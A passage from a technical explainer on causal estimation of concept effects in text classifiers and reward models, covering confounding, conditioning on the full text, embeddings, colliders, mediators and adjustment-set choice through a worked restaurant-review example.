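Probes also affect the unadjusted difference, because auditors sometimes use them to label unannotated inputs. If the probe mislabels some food complaints as service complaints, the "service" group contains more food complaints than it would with careful human labels, which increases the bias.

Rane and colleagues measured how the errors of linear probes grow as concepts become more correlated. They used simulated images and 100 labeled concepts, only 15 of which influenced the networks' internal activity, and computed each concept's true importance by intervening on the simulation. As the correlation between the irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of 8 to 12. Regression methods that hold the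 other concepts fixed showed no such rise, but even with no correlation, they assigned the irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as Rane and colleagues' proposed method did.

### Reward models

The largest change since 2019 is in what researchers can compare estimates against. Language models can now rewrite a text on request, which Feder and colleagues considered intractable in most cases. Benchmarks such as CEBaB and LIBERTy (Toker and colleagues) also supply texts in several versions. Researchers can therefore estimate the error for models in practical use.

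In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) did so for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can use the scores to train it. They began with cases where they expected the true effect to be about zero. In one, they added typos only to movie reviews that start with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, but typos lower it. As they added more typos, the unadjusted difference increasingly made it look as if starting with a vowel lowered the score.

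They also tested a sentiment classifier on 9,374 movie reviews, varying how strongly length correlated with positive sentiment. The unadjusted difference for length closely followed this correlation, while their estimate, which uses rewritten reviews, stayed near zero. The classifier was the same throughout, so only the choice of reviews could have changed the unadjusted difference.

They then tested several leading reward models, for which the true effects are unknown and the rewritten texts are the best available reference. Compared with estimates from those texts, the unadjusted difference greatly overstated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and understated the effect of sentiment. Developers have long worried that reward models favor long answers, but Reber and colleagues argue that much of this apparent preference may be an artifact of unadjusted comparisons. One of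 the models they tested, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct such biases in an earlier model. Its improvement on length looked large in the unadjusted comparison but smaller when measured with the rewritten texts, which also gave some evidence that the new model may penalize complex answers.

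## Why not simply condition on the whole input?

Holding the food complaint fixed removes all the bias in the running example because food is the only other concept that f responds to. A real classifier may respond to hundreds of others, such as noise, prices, sarcasm and the length of the review, and most datasets have labels for only a few of them. But all of them are in the text, so comparing only reviews with the same text seems to hold every possible confounder fixed without anyone having to list them. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, describe adjusting for the entire text as a natural idea and explain why it fails.

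In the causal diagram, the classifier receives only the text, X, so conditioning on X closes every back-door path from the service complaint to the score. But the complaint's own effect on the score also passes through the text. How the comparison fails depends on whether the concept or the text comes first.

### When the concept comes before the text

In the causal model that Goyal and colleagues use, a diner decides to complain and then writes the review, so the order is T → X → f(X). Diners with different intentions can write the same words. "We waited an hour for a table" may be a complaint or a remark about how popular the restaurant is.

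The running example has no room for such texts yet, because its score depends on T exactly. A small change makes room. Let M measure how harsh the text itself is about the service, and let

f = 0.9 − 0.1M − 0.6Z

When the diner means to complain about the service, M lies between 0 and 2 and averages 1. Otherwise M lies between −1 and 1 and averages 0, where negative values mean praise. If this holds whether or not the review complains about the food, every average in the original example stays the same, and the concept effect is still −0.10.

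Suppose "We waited an hour for a table" has M = 0.5 and no food complaint, so its score is 0.85. Among reviews with exactly this text, the average score is 0.85 for diners who meant to complain and 0.85 for diners who didn't. The same happens with any text x that both kinds of diner write:

E[f(X) | X = x, T = 1] − E[f(X) | X = x, T = 0] = f(x) − f(x) = 0

The average of these differences over all such texts is also zero. The derivation doesn't depend on how strongly f reacts to service complaints, so replacing the 0.1 in the formula with any other number would still give zero.

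The text is a *post-treatment variable*, meaning one that the target concept affects. It is also a mediator that carries the concept's whole effect, so holding it fixed blocks the only causal path. Pearl's back-door criterion excludes the text from the adjustment set for this reason. Goyal and colleagues make the same point about images, where the pixels are "causally downstream from the concepts", so an analyst can't simply condition on them.

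### When the text comes before the concept

In most datasets, T is a label that an annotator assigned after reading the review. The text therefore comes before T and is not a post-treatment variable, so the objection about a blocked path does not apply. However, conditioning on the whole text violates the overlap assumption.

The *propensity score* is the probability that an input has the target concept, given the adjustment variables. If the annotator follows a consistent rule, the propensity score given the full text is always 0 or 1. Every review that reads "The waiter ignored us all evening" gets the label T = 1, so there are no reviews with that text and T = 0 whose scores could be averaged. The difference for this text is therefore undefined, whereas in the previous case it was zero. *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) makes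 the same point that two documents cannot have the same words and differ on the feature. Likewise, no two shopping bags with identical contents differ in whether they contain wine.

This order of events also affects what "the effect of T" can mean. Changing the annotator's label from 1 to 0 leaves the text and the score unchanged. The words have to change for the concept to change, and Tierney and colleagues point out that new words can change other things too.

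Both orders can apply to the same dataset. In Tierney and colleagues' diagram, a document's label comes before its words, because an experimenter can choose whether to hand out polite or impolite messages. The reader then infers politeness from the words. If the label always matches what readers infer, it is both a cause of the text and perfectly predictable from it.

*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) addresses both problems with one assumption, separability. The target feature must not be a function of the confounding features, which ensures overlap, and the confounding features must not be a function of the target feature, which excludes post-treatment variables. A food complaint can meet both requirements, but the full text meets neither, because X determines T and changes whenever T does.

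### Random answers do not help

Even where overlap holds and no path is blocked, a fixed classifier gives a single number f(x) for each text x. Conditioning on x therefore leaves no variation in the output for T or any other variable to explain.

This problem might seem to disappear when the classifier is a language model that someone has prompted to answer "positive" or "negative". Such models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same review can get different answers on different runs. Let S be 1 if the answer is "positive", and let p(x) be the probability of that answer for text x. The random choice depends on the text and on chance, but not on what the diner had in mind, so

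E[S | X = x, T = 1] = p(x) = E[S | X = x, T = 0]

Suppose the model calls "We waited an hour for a table" positive 85% of the time, and an analyst runs it 1,000 times on a copy from a diner who meant to complain and 1,000 times on an identical copy from one who didn't. The two rates would typically differ by a percentage point or two through chance, and more runs would bring the difference closer to zero. The output now varies between runs, but not because of T, the diner's intent. If T is instead an annotator's label, there is no second copy with the other label, and running the model more times doesn't produce one.

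### Exact matches and embeddings

Suppose an analyst conditions on the whole input by grouping 10,000 restaurant reviews by exact text. A few short reviews, such as "Great food!", may appear several times, always with the same score and, under a consistent labeling rule, the same label. Nearly every other review is alone in its group. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, describe the same problem with a university's course descriptions. Almost none recurs, so there is no comparable group.

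The usual next step is to replace the text with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The analyst then regresses the score on T and the embedding, which compares similar reviews instead of identical ones. Write T̂ and f̂ for the best linear predictions of T and f(X) from the embedding alone. The coefficient on T is then

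Σ (T − T̂)(f − f̂) / Σ (T − T̂)²

where the sums run over the reviews. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, use a more flexible version of this calculation. A richer embedding predicts both T and f(X) better, so the numerator and the denominator both shrink. If the embedding predicts both perfectly, the coefficient is 0/0.

What happens on the way there depends on what the embedding picks up first. The version of the example with M shows one possible sequence:

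| What the embedding contains | Coefficient on T |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.46 |
| Food complaint | −0.10 |
| Food complaint and a measure of M that is half noise | −0.05 |
| Food complaint and a measure of M that is one-tenth noise | −0.01 |
| Food complaint and M exactly | 0.00 |
| Food complaint, M exactly and T exactly | Any number |

"Half noise" means that, among reviews with the same values of T and Z, half of the measure's variation is error. Adding the food complaint corrects the estimate. After that, each improvement in the embedding makes the estimate worse, because a service complaint affects the score through M. The coefficient is then −0.10 times the share of noise. An analyst who saw only the coefficients could easily mistake the change from −0.46 to 0.00 for steady progress in removing confounding.

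In the last row, the embedding has a coordinate equal to T. Adding 5 to the coefficient on T and subtracting 5 from the coefficient on that coordinate leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data cannot determine the coefficient on T. Ridge regression, a common method that penalizes large coefficients, gives a single answer by spreading the effect evenly over identical variables. With the original classifier, f = 0.9 − 0.1T − 0.6Z, and a very small penalty, it would put −0.05 on T if the embedding contained Z and one copy of T. With 99 copies, it would put −0.001 on T, even though the classifier and its true effect are the same in both cases.

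Neural networks have a similar weakness. Gui and Veitch warn that a model trained to predict the outcome from the label and the text may use only the text, which would make the estimated effect zero. They therefore train one predictor on texts with the target concept and another on texts without it. This would not help an analyst studying a fixed classifier. If both predictors learn f perfectly, they agree on every text and the estimated effect is again zero. If they disagree about a text that complains about the service, the disagreement may come from the predictor trained without such texts.

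### How much of the concept an embedding reveals

Embeddings often contain enough information to cause this problem. Feldman and colleagues had three language models write texts in which a chosen feature was strong or weak. Ordinary embeddings of the texts predicted almost perfectly whether the feature was strong or weak.

Neubrander and colleagues, who see ignorability and overlap as competing requirements, prove a limit on how much overlap an embedding can leave. Let R be the lowest error rate with which any method could predict T from the embedding. For any α between 0 and 0.5,

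share of texts with a propensity score between α and 1 − α ≤ R/α

In the running example, an analyst can guess the service complaint from the food complaint alone with an error rate of 20%. If the analyst can guess it from an embedding with an error rate of 1%, the embedding must contain information about the service complaint that the food complaint doesn't provide. By the formula, at most 10% of reviews can then have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9, whereas every review has a score of 0.2 or 0.8 when only the food complaint is held fixed. Neubrander and colleagues ran simulations in which they represented each document by its mix of topics, including the topics that defined the target concept. On average, 99.98% of documents had estimated propensity scores outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

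Tierney and colleagues tested how such representations affect an estimate. They asked people to write political arguments with or without intellectual humility, which includes admitting uncertainty and respecting the other side. Other people edited the arguments to reverse only the humility, and a third group rated the results. The pairs provided a reference for the true effect. To create a harder test, the researchers dropped some texts so that humility became correlated with respectfulness, strengthened the influence of respectfulness on the ratings, and built in an effect of humility.

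Among other methods, Tierney and colleagues tried TextCause, an algorithm from *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) that adjusts for a language model's representation of the text. It estimated effects of about zero for all six ratings. A much cruder method, which estimated propensity scores from word counts, was consistently close to the true effects. Tierney and colleagues conclude that TextCause's representation had encoded humility itself. This is plausible because a representation that had only missed the confounders should have produced an estimate close to the unadjusted difference.

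On Amazon product reviews with simulated outcomes, however, TextCause gave an estimate close to the unadjusted difference. In one test by Neubrander and colleagues, its bias was 0.153, compared with 0.151 with no adjustment. They suggest that the representation had not retained the confounders. So adjusting for a representation of the full text can remove a real effect in one dataset and leave the confounding in place in another, and the analyst can't tell from the estimate alone which has happened.

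### The text as a collider

In the table above, the coefficient moves from −0.10 toward zero. It can also move outside that range, because the text is a collider, a common effect of all the concepts in it. Conditioning on the text, like conditioning on whether a review was forwarded to the manager, can create an association between complaints that are otherwise unrelated.

When the whole text is fixed, this association cannot change the result, because f gives a text the same score regardless of why it was written. The association biases the estimate when the analyst holds only part of the text fixed.

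Take the original classifier again, but suppose that the two complaints are unrelated and that each appears in half of the reviews. There is no confounding, so the unadjusted difference is correct at −0.10. Suppose also that the phrase "never again" appears in half of the reviews with at least one complaint and in no others, and that f ignores it. An analyst who decides to hold the phrase fixed, just to be safe, gets these averages:

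| Reviews | Average score with service complaint | Average score without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "never again" | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Without "never again" | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

Reviews that contain the phrase but don't complain about the service must all complain about the food, which is why they score so badly. Averaging the two differences, weighted by group size, gives −0.05, half the true effect. Adjusting for the phrase created this bias, even though the phrase has no influence on the classifier.

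The same thing happens in experiments on people. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, showed 1,234 participants a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. This lowered support for keeping her in her post by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. That estimate needs no adjustment because the assignment was random.

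They then adjusted for how far participants thought Eid's political views were from their own, which they had asked about after showing the biography. The estimate shrank to −0.057. It was +0.257 among participants who felt close to her views and −0.460 among the rest. The line about Trump had made Eid seem more conservative, so the participants who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it. Random assignment had made the participants who read the line comparable to those who didn't, but the adjusted estimate compared people with different politics.

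Montgomery and colleagues show that conditioning on a post-treatment variable can bias an estimate in either direction and by any amount, even if the variable has no effect on the outcome. The mistake is common. Of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014, 46.7% conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected. Conditioning on a classifier's whole input is an unusual case because the size of the bias is known, and it exactly cancels the effect wherever the comparison is defined.

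### When the outcome comes from a human reader

Much of the research on texts as causes is about people. Pryzant and colleagues, for example, ask whether a polite complaint gets a faster response. Two people can react differently to the same text, so the outcome varies even when the text is fixed. Whether the other problems remain depends on what T stands for:

| What T stands for | Source of the outcome | Causal path blocked? | Overlap missing? | Outcome constant for a given text? |
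|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's intention | Fixed classifier | Yes | Except for ambiguous texts | Yes |
| Writer's intention | Human readers | Yes | Except for ambiguous texts | No |
| Label that follows from the text | Fixed classifier | No | Yes | Yes |
| Label that follows from the text | Human readers | No | Yes | No |
| Each reader's own impression | Human readers | No | Not if readers disagree | No |

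If T is the writer's intention and readers see only the text, the intention can affect them only through the words, so conditioning on the text gives an expected difference of zero, as with the language model's random answers. If T follows from the text by a fixed rule, no text has both values of T, however much readers' reactions vary. Pryzant and colleagues therefore require overlap only within levels of the other properties that readers perceive, such as the topic, not within levels of the full text. Finding a representation that keeps those properties and drops the target concept is a separate problem.

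In the last row, both values of T can occur for one text, because some readers of "We waited an hour for a table" will see a complaint and others won't. A reader's impression comes after the text, so conditioning on the text doesn't block its effect, and all three problems are gone. But the readers themselves can now confound the comparison, since a reader who is quick to see complaints may also be harsher in general. Tierney and colleagues note that this confounding becomes possible once people interpret the same document differently. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) propose addressing it by using the feature actually present in the text as an instrument, a source of variation in readers' impressions that doesn't depend on who the reader is.

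Wibisono and Wang get overlap in another way. They give each text a score, such as the share of raters who would call it formal, and keep the score away from 0 and 1. They then treat "formal" as the result of a coin toss with that probability, so any text can come up formal or informal. This gives overlap, but conditioning on the exact text would still give an effect of zero, because the toss doesn't change how anyone responds to a text that is already written. They avoid this by comparing two mixes of different texts, one weighted toward high scores and the other toward low ones.

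A fixed classifier always gives the same output for the same text, so an analyst has to estimate a concept's effect by comparing different texts. The analyst also has to decide which other concepts should match across those texts.

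## Which other concepts have to be held fixed?

In the running example, holding the food complaint fixed gives an estimated effect of −0.10 for a service complaint. This is correct if service and food complaints occur together because some restaurants are short of staff. But other explanations fit the same reviews, and under some of them the effect is much larger.

### One table, two answers

Suppose complaining about the service leads people to complain about the food. For example, a diner who has just criticized the waiter might look for other faults and mention cold soup they would otherwise have left out. If this accounts for the whole association, adding a service complaint to every review would raise the share with a food complaint from 20% to 80%. The average score would be 0.32 with the service complaint and 0.78 without it, so the total effect would be −0.46, the same as the unadjusted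 difference.

Staff shortages and angry diners can produce exactly the same four groups of reviews, in the same proportions and with the same scores. No calculation on the reviews can tell the two explanations apart, and collecting more reviews wouldn't help. Both could also be partly true. Let d be the increase in the share of food complaints that service complaints cause. Then

total effect = −0.10 − 0.6d

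The share of food complaints differs by 0.6 between reviews with and without a service complaint, but we can't tell from the reviews how much of that difference is d. If d is 0.2 and staff shortages account for the rest, the total effect is −0.22. In that case, the adjusted estimate is too small and the unadjusted estimate is too large.

VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, points out that statistics alone usually can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator. In a study of exercise and heart disease, for example, body mass index could be either, because exercise may lower a person's weight, but a very heavy person may also find it harder to exercise. Epidemiologists can sometimes avoid this problem by using a weight recorded a year before the exercise. The concepts in a review all appear at once, so the analyst has no earlier measurement to use and has to rely on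 knowledge of how people write reviews.

### Direct and total effects

The ambiguity matters less under Goyal and colleagues' definition of the concept effect. Their atomic intervention overwrites the service complaint and leaves every other concept as it was, so the concept effect is −0.10 whether or not service complaints lead to food complaints. This is a direct effect, since any mediators stay fixed.

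Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, hold confounders fixed but let mediators change with the concept, which gives a total effect. They add the mediators to the adjustment set only when they want the direct effect. The reference effects in LIBERTy, the benchmark by Toker and colleagues, are also total effects.

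Gat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a patient who writes to an online doctor about a bad cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In their causal diagram, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, and a bad cough can itself cause a sore throat. For the direct effect of the cough, they asked GPT-4 to make the cough milder and keep the other two symptoms. For the total effect, they asked it to keep only the loss of taste and told it that the cough could affect the throat. The sore throat stayed much the same in one of the two resulting versions and became milder in the other. Gat and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over several versions, but caution that a language model's versions may not accurately reflect how often a milder cough would come with a milder sore throat.

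Other researchers want the direct effect. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test whether the reasons a language model gives for an answer match the concepts that influenced it. They expect an honest explanation to mention the concepts that influenced the answer directly, rather than those that influenced it through other concepts. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and picked the woman in 74 of 100 runs. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model picked the other candidate, now the woman, in 70 of 100 runs, yet its explanations never mentioned gender. If the swap had also changed the candidates' skills, the skills could have explained the switch.

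The indirect effect is the part of an effect that runs through mediators. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines it for edited images as the effect of giving the mediators the values they would have after the change while the target concept keeps its original value. If service complaints cause the food complaints in the running example, the indirect effect is the change in score when the share of food complaints goes from 20% to 80% and everything else stays fixed. This is −0.36, and adding the direct effect of −0.10 gives the total effect of −0.46.

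The direct and indirect effects do not always sum to the total effect. In the variant where a service complaint lowers the score by 0.10 only when there is no food complaint, the total effect is −0.38 and the indirect effect is still −0.36. But the direct effect is −0.08 if food complaints stay at 20% and −0.02 if they stay at 80%. Using −0.08 gives a sum of −0.44. Rountree and colleagues, who treat the concept representations inside a network as mediators, add a separate interaction term to account for this kind of difference. Anyone who reports a direct effect should therefore say at what level the mediators were fixed. The concept effect is −0.05 because it uses the rate of food complaints in the whole population, which is 50%.

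The direct effect is usually the better choice for auditing the classifier, because the total effect also depends on how diners write. For example, the classifier f = 0.9 − 0.6Z ignores service complaints, but they would have a total effect of −0.36 on its score if they led to food complaints. A restaurant owner who wants to know how much a friendlier waiter would improve the scores needs the total effect, because a drop in food complaints would be part of the benefit.

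### The back-door criterion

The back-door criterion requires the adjustment set to block every back-door path and to exclude anything that the target concept causes. According to Cinelli and colleagues, a set blocks a path if it includes a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set leaves out both the collider and everything the collider causes. If the set meets the criterion, comparing reviews that match on the variables in the set gives the total effect.

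The rule is simpler for the direct effect, because the classifier's only input is the text. Anything associated with the service complaint can affect the score only through a concept in the text that f responds to. If the analyst holds all the other such concepts fixed, only the service complaint's own influence remains. The analyst doesn't need to know how the concepts affect one another, such as whether service complaints lead to food complaints or the other way round.

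The simpler rule needs a complete list of concepts, though. Suppose that service complaints and price complaints are unrelated and that each appears in half of the reviews. Either one can prompt a food complaint, whose probability is 0.2, plus 0.3 if there is a service complaint and 0.3 if there is a price complaint. The score is

f = 0.9 − 0.1T − 0.3Z − 0.3P

where P = 1 if the review complains about the price. If nobody has labeled the price complaints, holding the food complaint fixed gives −0.07 instead of the correct direct effect of −0.10. Among reviews with a food complaint, those without a service complaint are more likely to have a price complaint, which makes them look worse. The food complaint is a mediator here, but it is also a collider between service and price. The total effect is −0.19, and it needs no adjustment at all.

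### The role of each concept

The answer for any single concept depends on how it relates to the service complaint and to the score:

| Role of the other concept | Example | Hold fixed for the direct effect? | Hold fixed for the total effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A crowded restaurant, which slows the service and puts diners off | Yes | Yes |
| Correlate through dataset selection | A food complaint in a dataset of clear-cut reviews | Yes | Yes |
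| Mediator | A food complaint that the service complaint prompted | Yes | No |
| Collider | The overall tone, as an annotator labels it | No | No |
| Concept that f ignores | A mention of parking | Usually no need | Usually no need |
| Concept that moves f but is unrelated to T | Praise for the dessert | Optional, for precision | Optional, for precision |
| Concept that predicts T but doesn't move f | The review answers a form that asks about service | No | No |

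A common cause leaves a back-door path open, so the analyst has to hold fixed either the cause or another concept that blocks the path. Cinelli and colleagues point out that a variable can also confound the total effect by causing both the target concept and one of its mediators. For instance, first-time visitors might be more likely to complain about the service and also more likely to write "we won't be back". Whether the diner is new then belongs in the adjustment set for the total effect, even if f ignores it.

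Two concepts can also be correlated only because of how someone compiled the dataset. Imagine a booking site where service and food complaints are unrelated and each appears in half of the reviews. A researcher who wants clear-cut examples keeps every review that has both complaints or neither, and only a quarter of the rest. This produces the dataset of the running example, with 40% of reviews in each of the two matching groups and 10% in each mixed group. The unadjusted difference is −0.10 on the whole site but −0.46 in the researcher's dataset. Selection is a collider here, and the researcher has already conditioned on it. Holding the food complaint fixed brings the difference back to −0.10.

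Holding a mediator fixed removes part of the total effect. Holding fixed something that the mediator causes also removes part of it, though usually less. If "we won't be back" is a mediator, a box marked "I would not recommend this restaurant" may carry much of the same information, so it should stay out of the adjustment set too.

Controlling for overall tone can distort the estimate, even though comparing equally negative reviews sounds fair. Suppose annotators label a review as negative if it contains a food or service complaint. In the running example, negative reviews with a service complaint average 0.32 and those without one average 0.30, so a service complaint seems to raise the score by 0.02. As with "never again", this happens because the reviews without a service complaint must all have a food complaint, which lowers the score far more.

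Holding the food complaint fixed as well would close the path that conditioning on the tone label opened. But among reviews with no food complaint, the tone is negative exactly when there is a service complaint, so overlap fails for half of the data. If f responds to tone itself, tone is a mediator as well as a collider. The direct effect with tone fixed would then be the effect of complaining without sounding negative, and few reviews could be used to estimate it.

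A concept that f ignores does not itself bias the estimate. Holding it fixed is unnecessary and can make the estimate less precise by splitting the reviews into smaller groups. But holding it fixed is useful when it stands in for a concept that nobody has labeled. For example, mentions of short staffing might stand in for unlabeled food complaints.

Ignoring praise for the dessert adds noise to the estimate but does not bias it. Suppose that half of all reviews praise the dessert, regardless of their complaints, and that f adds 0.1 for this praise and subtracts 0.1 otherwise. In a sample of 1,000 reviews, the estimate that holds only the food complaint fixed has a standard error of about 0.008. If the analyst also holds the dessert praise fixed, the standard error falls to zero, because nothing else affects this classifier's score.

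An instrument, in the last row of the table, is a variable that affects the target concept and is related to the output only through it. Holding an instrument fixed can amplify any remaining confounding. Suppose nobody has labeled the food complaints, and a random half of the diners filled in a form with a question about service. The question raises the share of service complaints from 0% to 40% among diners with no food complaint, and from 60% to 100% among those with one. Averaged over the two forms, the shares are 20% and 80%, as in the running example, so the unadjusted difference is −0.46. Comparing only diners who got the same form gives −0.53. The confounding is larger because holding the form fixed removes the variation in service complaints that the form causes, so a larger share of what remains comes from the food.

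### When nobody knows the full diagram

Cinelli and colleagues point out that software can pick the adjustment set if the causal diagram is complete. Analysts rarely have a complete diagram. VanderWeele criticizes two common shortcuts. The first is to adjust for everything that comes before the treatment, but an early variable can still be a collider between two hidden causes. The second is to adjust only for variables that cause both the treatment and the outcome. This can leave out a variable that blocks the path from an unmeasured common cause, as the food complaint blocks the path from the staff shortage.

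VanderWeele proposes adjusting for every variable that precedes the treatment and causes the treatment, the outcome or both. If some subset of the measured variables is enough to remove the confounding, this set is enough too. VanderWeele would also leave out known instruments and include proxies for unmeasured common causes. He expects the exclusion of instruments to apply rarely, because identifying one requires enough knowledge to rule out any connection to the outcome except through the treatment. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* recommends the same strategy. It warns that software may reject the resulting set if the diagram includes confounding that the set can't remove, and that following the software could be a mistake.

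Applying the proposal to a restaurant review means asking whether each concept makes people complain about the service and whether f responds to it. An auditor can answer the second question more easily than an epidemiologist could, because the auditor can edit a few reviews and run f again. The first question still requires judgment, as does deciding whether a concept precedes the service complaint or follows from it.

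### Should the true label be held fixed?

The true label, the answer the classifier is supposed to predict, is the easiest variable to hold fixed because datasets for training classifiers nearly always include it. Whether holding it fixed helps depends on whether the label causes the concepts or results from them.

LIBERTy's disease data consists of artificial forum posts that follow a known causal diagram. In the diagram, the disease is a common cause of the symptoms. For example, a migraine makes both dizziness and light sensitivity more likely, and neither symptom causes the other, so comparing patients with the same disease removes the confounding. Holding the disease fixed is enough to estimate the total effect of light sensitivity, because the diagram contains no other cause of it. For headaches, the analyst would also have to hold light sensitivity and nasal congestion fixed, because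 headaches depend on them too. Similarly, the label was the right variable to hold fixed for the colored bars of Goyal and colleagues, because they chose each bar's color according to its orientation, which was also the label.

With restaurants, the order is usually reversed, and the food and service produce the rating. Suppose each diner gives a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The chance of a thumbs down is 10%, plus 30 percentage points for a service complaint and 50 for a food complaint. In the running example, comparing only reviews with the same rating gives a difference of −0.28. This is closer to the direct effect of −0.10 than −0.46 is, because the rating contains some information about the food, but it is still almost three times the direct effect. If the two complaints were unrelated and each appeared in half of the reviews, the unadjusted difference would equal the direct effect, and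 holding the rating fixed would shrink it to about zero.

Once the analyst also holds the food complaint fixed, the thumb makes no difference here, because f gives the same score to all reviews that match on both complaints. A real classifier is very unlikely to do this.

A rating can also be either a cause or a consequence of a review's text, and Gat and colleagues allow for both in their diagram of CEBaB, the collection of edited restaurant reviews. A diner might decide on two stars and then write a review to justify them, in which case the rating is a mediator between the bad service and the text. CEBaB's ratings, however, came from annotators who had read the reviews. Such a rating is a consequence of the text, so holding it fixed can remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

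### Gender in a hiring model

LIBERTy also includes artificial personal statements from job applicants, which classifiers label by the applicant's quality. In the causal diagram for these statements, gender affects only education, and education affects work experience, volunteering, certificates and the quality label. Gender therefore has no direct effect on the label, only an effect through other concepts. Nothing in the diagram affects gender, so an analyst can estimate its total effect without adjusting for anything.

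The classifier's output may depend on the applicant's gender, which the statements mention, even though the label doesn't. To find this direct effect, an auditor can hold all the other concepts fixed. Holding only education fixed can give a misleading estimate. In this diagram, being male and being older both raise a person's education, so men with a given degree tend to be younger than women with the same degree. Younger applicants tend to have less work experience, so a classifier that favors experience would seem to penalize men, even if its output didn't depend on gender.

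Toker and colleagues measured how much five models reacted when gender changed, along with the concepts it affects in the diagram. Qwen-2.5, one of the models they had trained on the data, had a sensitivity of 0.361, close to gender's effect of 0.369 on the quality label. GPT-4o had the lowest, at 0.208. Toker and colleagues suggest that some language models react less to demographic concepts because their developers trained them to avoid such biases. But these are total effects, so even a model that used only education would have a sensitivity above zero. The figures can't show whether a model treats a man and a woman with the same qualifications differently.

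In an appendix, Toker and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell a language model which concepts to hold fixed. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro change one concept at a time in the personal statements, using four different instructions, and compared the resulting estimates with the reference effects for three trained classifiers. A perfect estimate has an error of zero. The ordering score is the share of comparisons in which the estimates correctly rank two changes by their effect on the probability of a given label, so guessing would score about 0.5.

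| Instruction | Average error | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|
| Change the target concept | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Change it and hold every other concept fixed | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Change it and hold the confounders fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Change it, hold the confounders fixed and list the mediators | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Toker and colleagues describe the last instruction as the best and use it in their other experiments. On both measures, the instruction to hold everything fixed did best on average. This is surprising because the reference effects are total effects, and this instruction stops the mediators from responding. One possible explanation is that Gemini didn't know the equations behind the diagram, so when it was free to change the mediators, it had to guess how much a different gender should change someone's education. A bad guess may be worse than no change. The differences are small, however,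 and none of the instructions did much better than guessing at the ordering.

### Stratification and its limits

Once the analyst has chosen an adjustment set, the simplest way to use it is stratification, the comparison within matching groups that gave −0.10 in the running example. With 1,000 reviews, it looks like this:

| Group | With a service complaint | Without a service complaint | Difference |
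|---|---|---|---|
| No food complaint | 100 reviews, average 0.80 | 400 reviews, average 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Food complaint | 400 reviews, average 0.20 | 100 reviews, average 0.30 | −0.10 |

The number of groups grows quickly as concepts are added to the adjustment set. Ten yes-or-no concepts produce 1,024 possible groups, more than there are reviews. The usual alternative is a regression, which handles groups with no reviews by assuming, for example, that the effects of the concepts add up. Cinelli and colleagues note that the regression coefficient equals the average effect if the relationship is linear, but may measure something else if it isn't.

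Strongly correlated concepts cause problems even when the adjustment set contains only one variable. Suppose that 99% of reviews with a food complaint also complain about the service, and that only 1% of the others do. The experiments of Goyal and colleagues include a mix at least this extreme. If half of 1,000 reviews complain about the food, about 495 contain both complaints, 495 contain neither, five complain only about the food, and five complain only about the service.

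The estimate depends entirely on those ten reviews. If f depended only on the two complaints, ten would be enough, because every review in a group would get the same score. But if f also depends on the dessert, as in the earlier example, and nobody has labeled it, the standard error rises from about 0.008 to 0.032. An effect of −0.10 could then easily be estimated as −0.05 or −0.15. Reducing the standard error to 0.008 again would take about 16,000 reviews.

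Labeling mistakes distort the estimate even more. Suppose annotators get 1% of the service labels wrong. They will miss the service complaint in about five of the 495 reviews that contain both complaints and count those five as having only a food complaint. Half of the food-only group is then mislabeled, and its average falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Similar errors raise the other mixed group's average from 0.80 to 0.85. The estimated effect is −0.05, half its true size.

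An analyst with a larger archive can search it for mixed reviews. Adding them doesn't bias the comparison within each group, but the final average still has to weight the groups by their shares of the original population. At 99% co-occurrence, the analyst would have to label about 20,000 reviews to find 100 of each mixed kind. At 99.9%, that rises to about 200,000, and if the two complaints always occur together, there are no mixed reviews to find.

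## What if a relevant concept was never annotated?

Holding a concept fixed requires a label for it, and most datasets label only a few concepts. Many methods assume nothing important is missing. Rountree and colleagues, for example, assume their list of concepts captures the key factors behind the model's outputs. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* assumes a Markovian model, which rules out hidden causes shared by two concepts.

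### The size of the bias

Suppose the score is linear, f = a + bT + cZ, and nobody has labeled Z. The earlier formula for the unadjusted difference then simplifies to

ConExp = b + c · [P(Z = 1 | T = 1) − P(Z = 1 | T = 0)]

The concept effect is b. The rest is omitted-variable bias, which equals the weight of the missing concept in f times the difference in its frequency between inputs with and without T. In the running example, this is the bias of −0.36 calculated earlier. If several concepts are missing, their biases add up.

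An analyst who can query f can find the weight by adding a food complaint to some reviews and running f again. But they can't learn from f how often diners who complain about the service also complain about the food, because that depends on the diners. The difference in frequency must be between −1 and 1, so with a weight of −0.6 and an unadjusted difference of −0.46, the effect is between −1.06 and +0.14.

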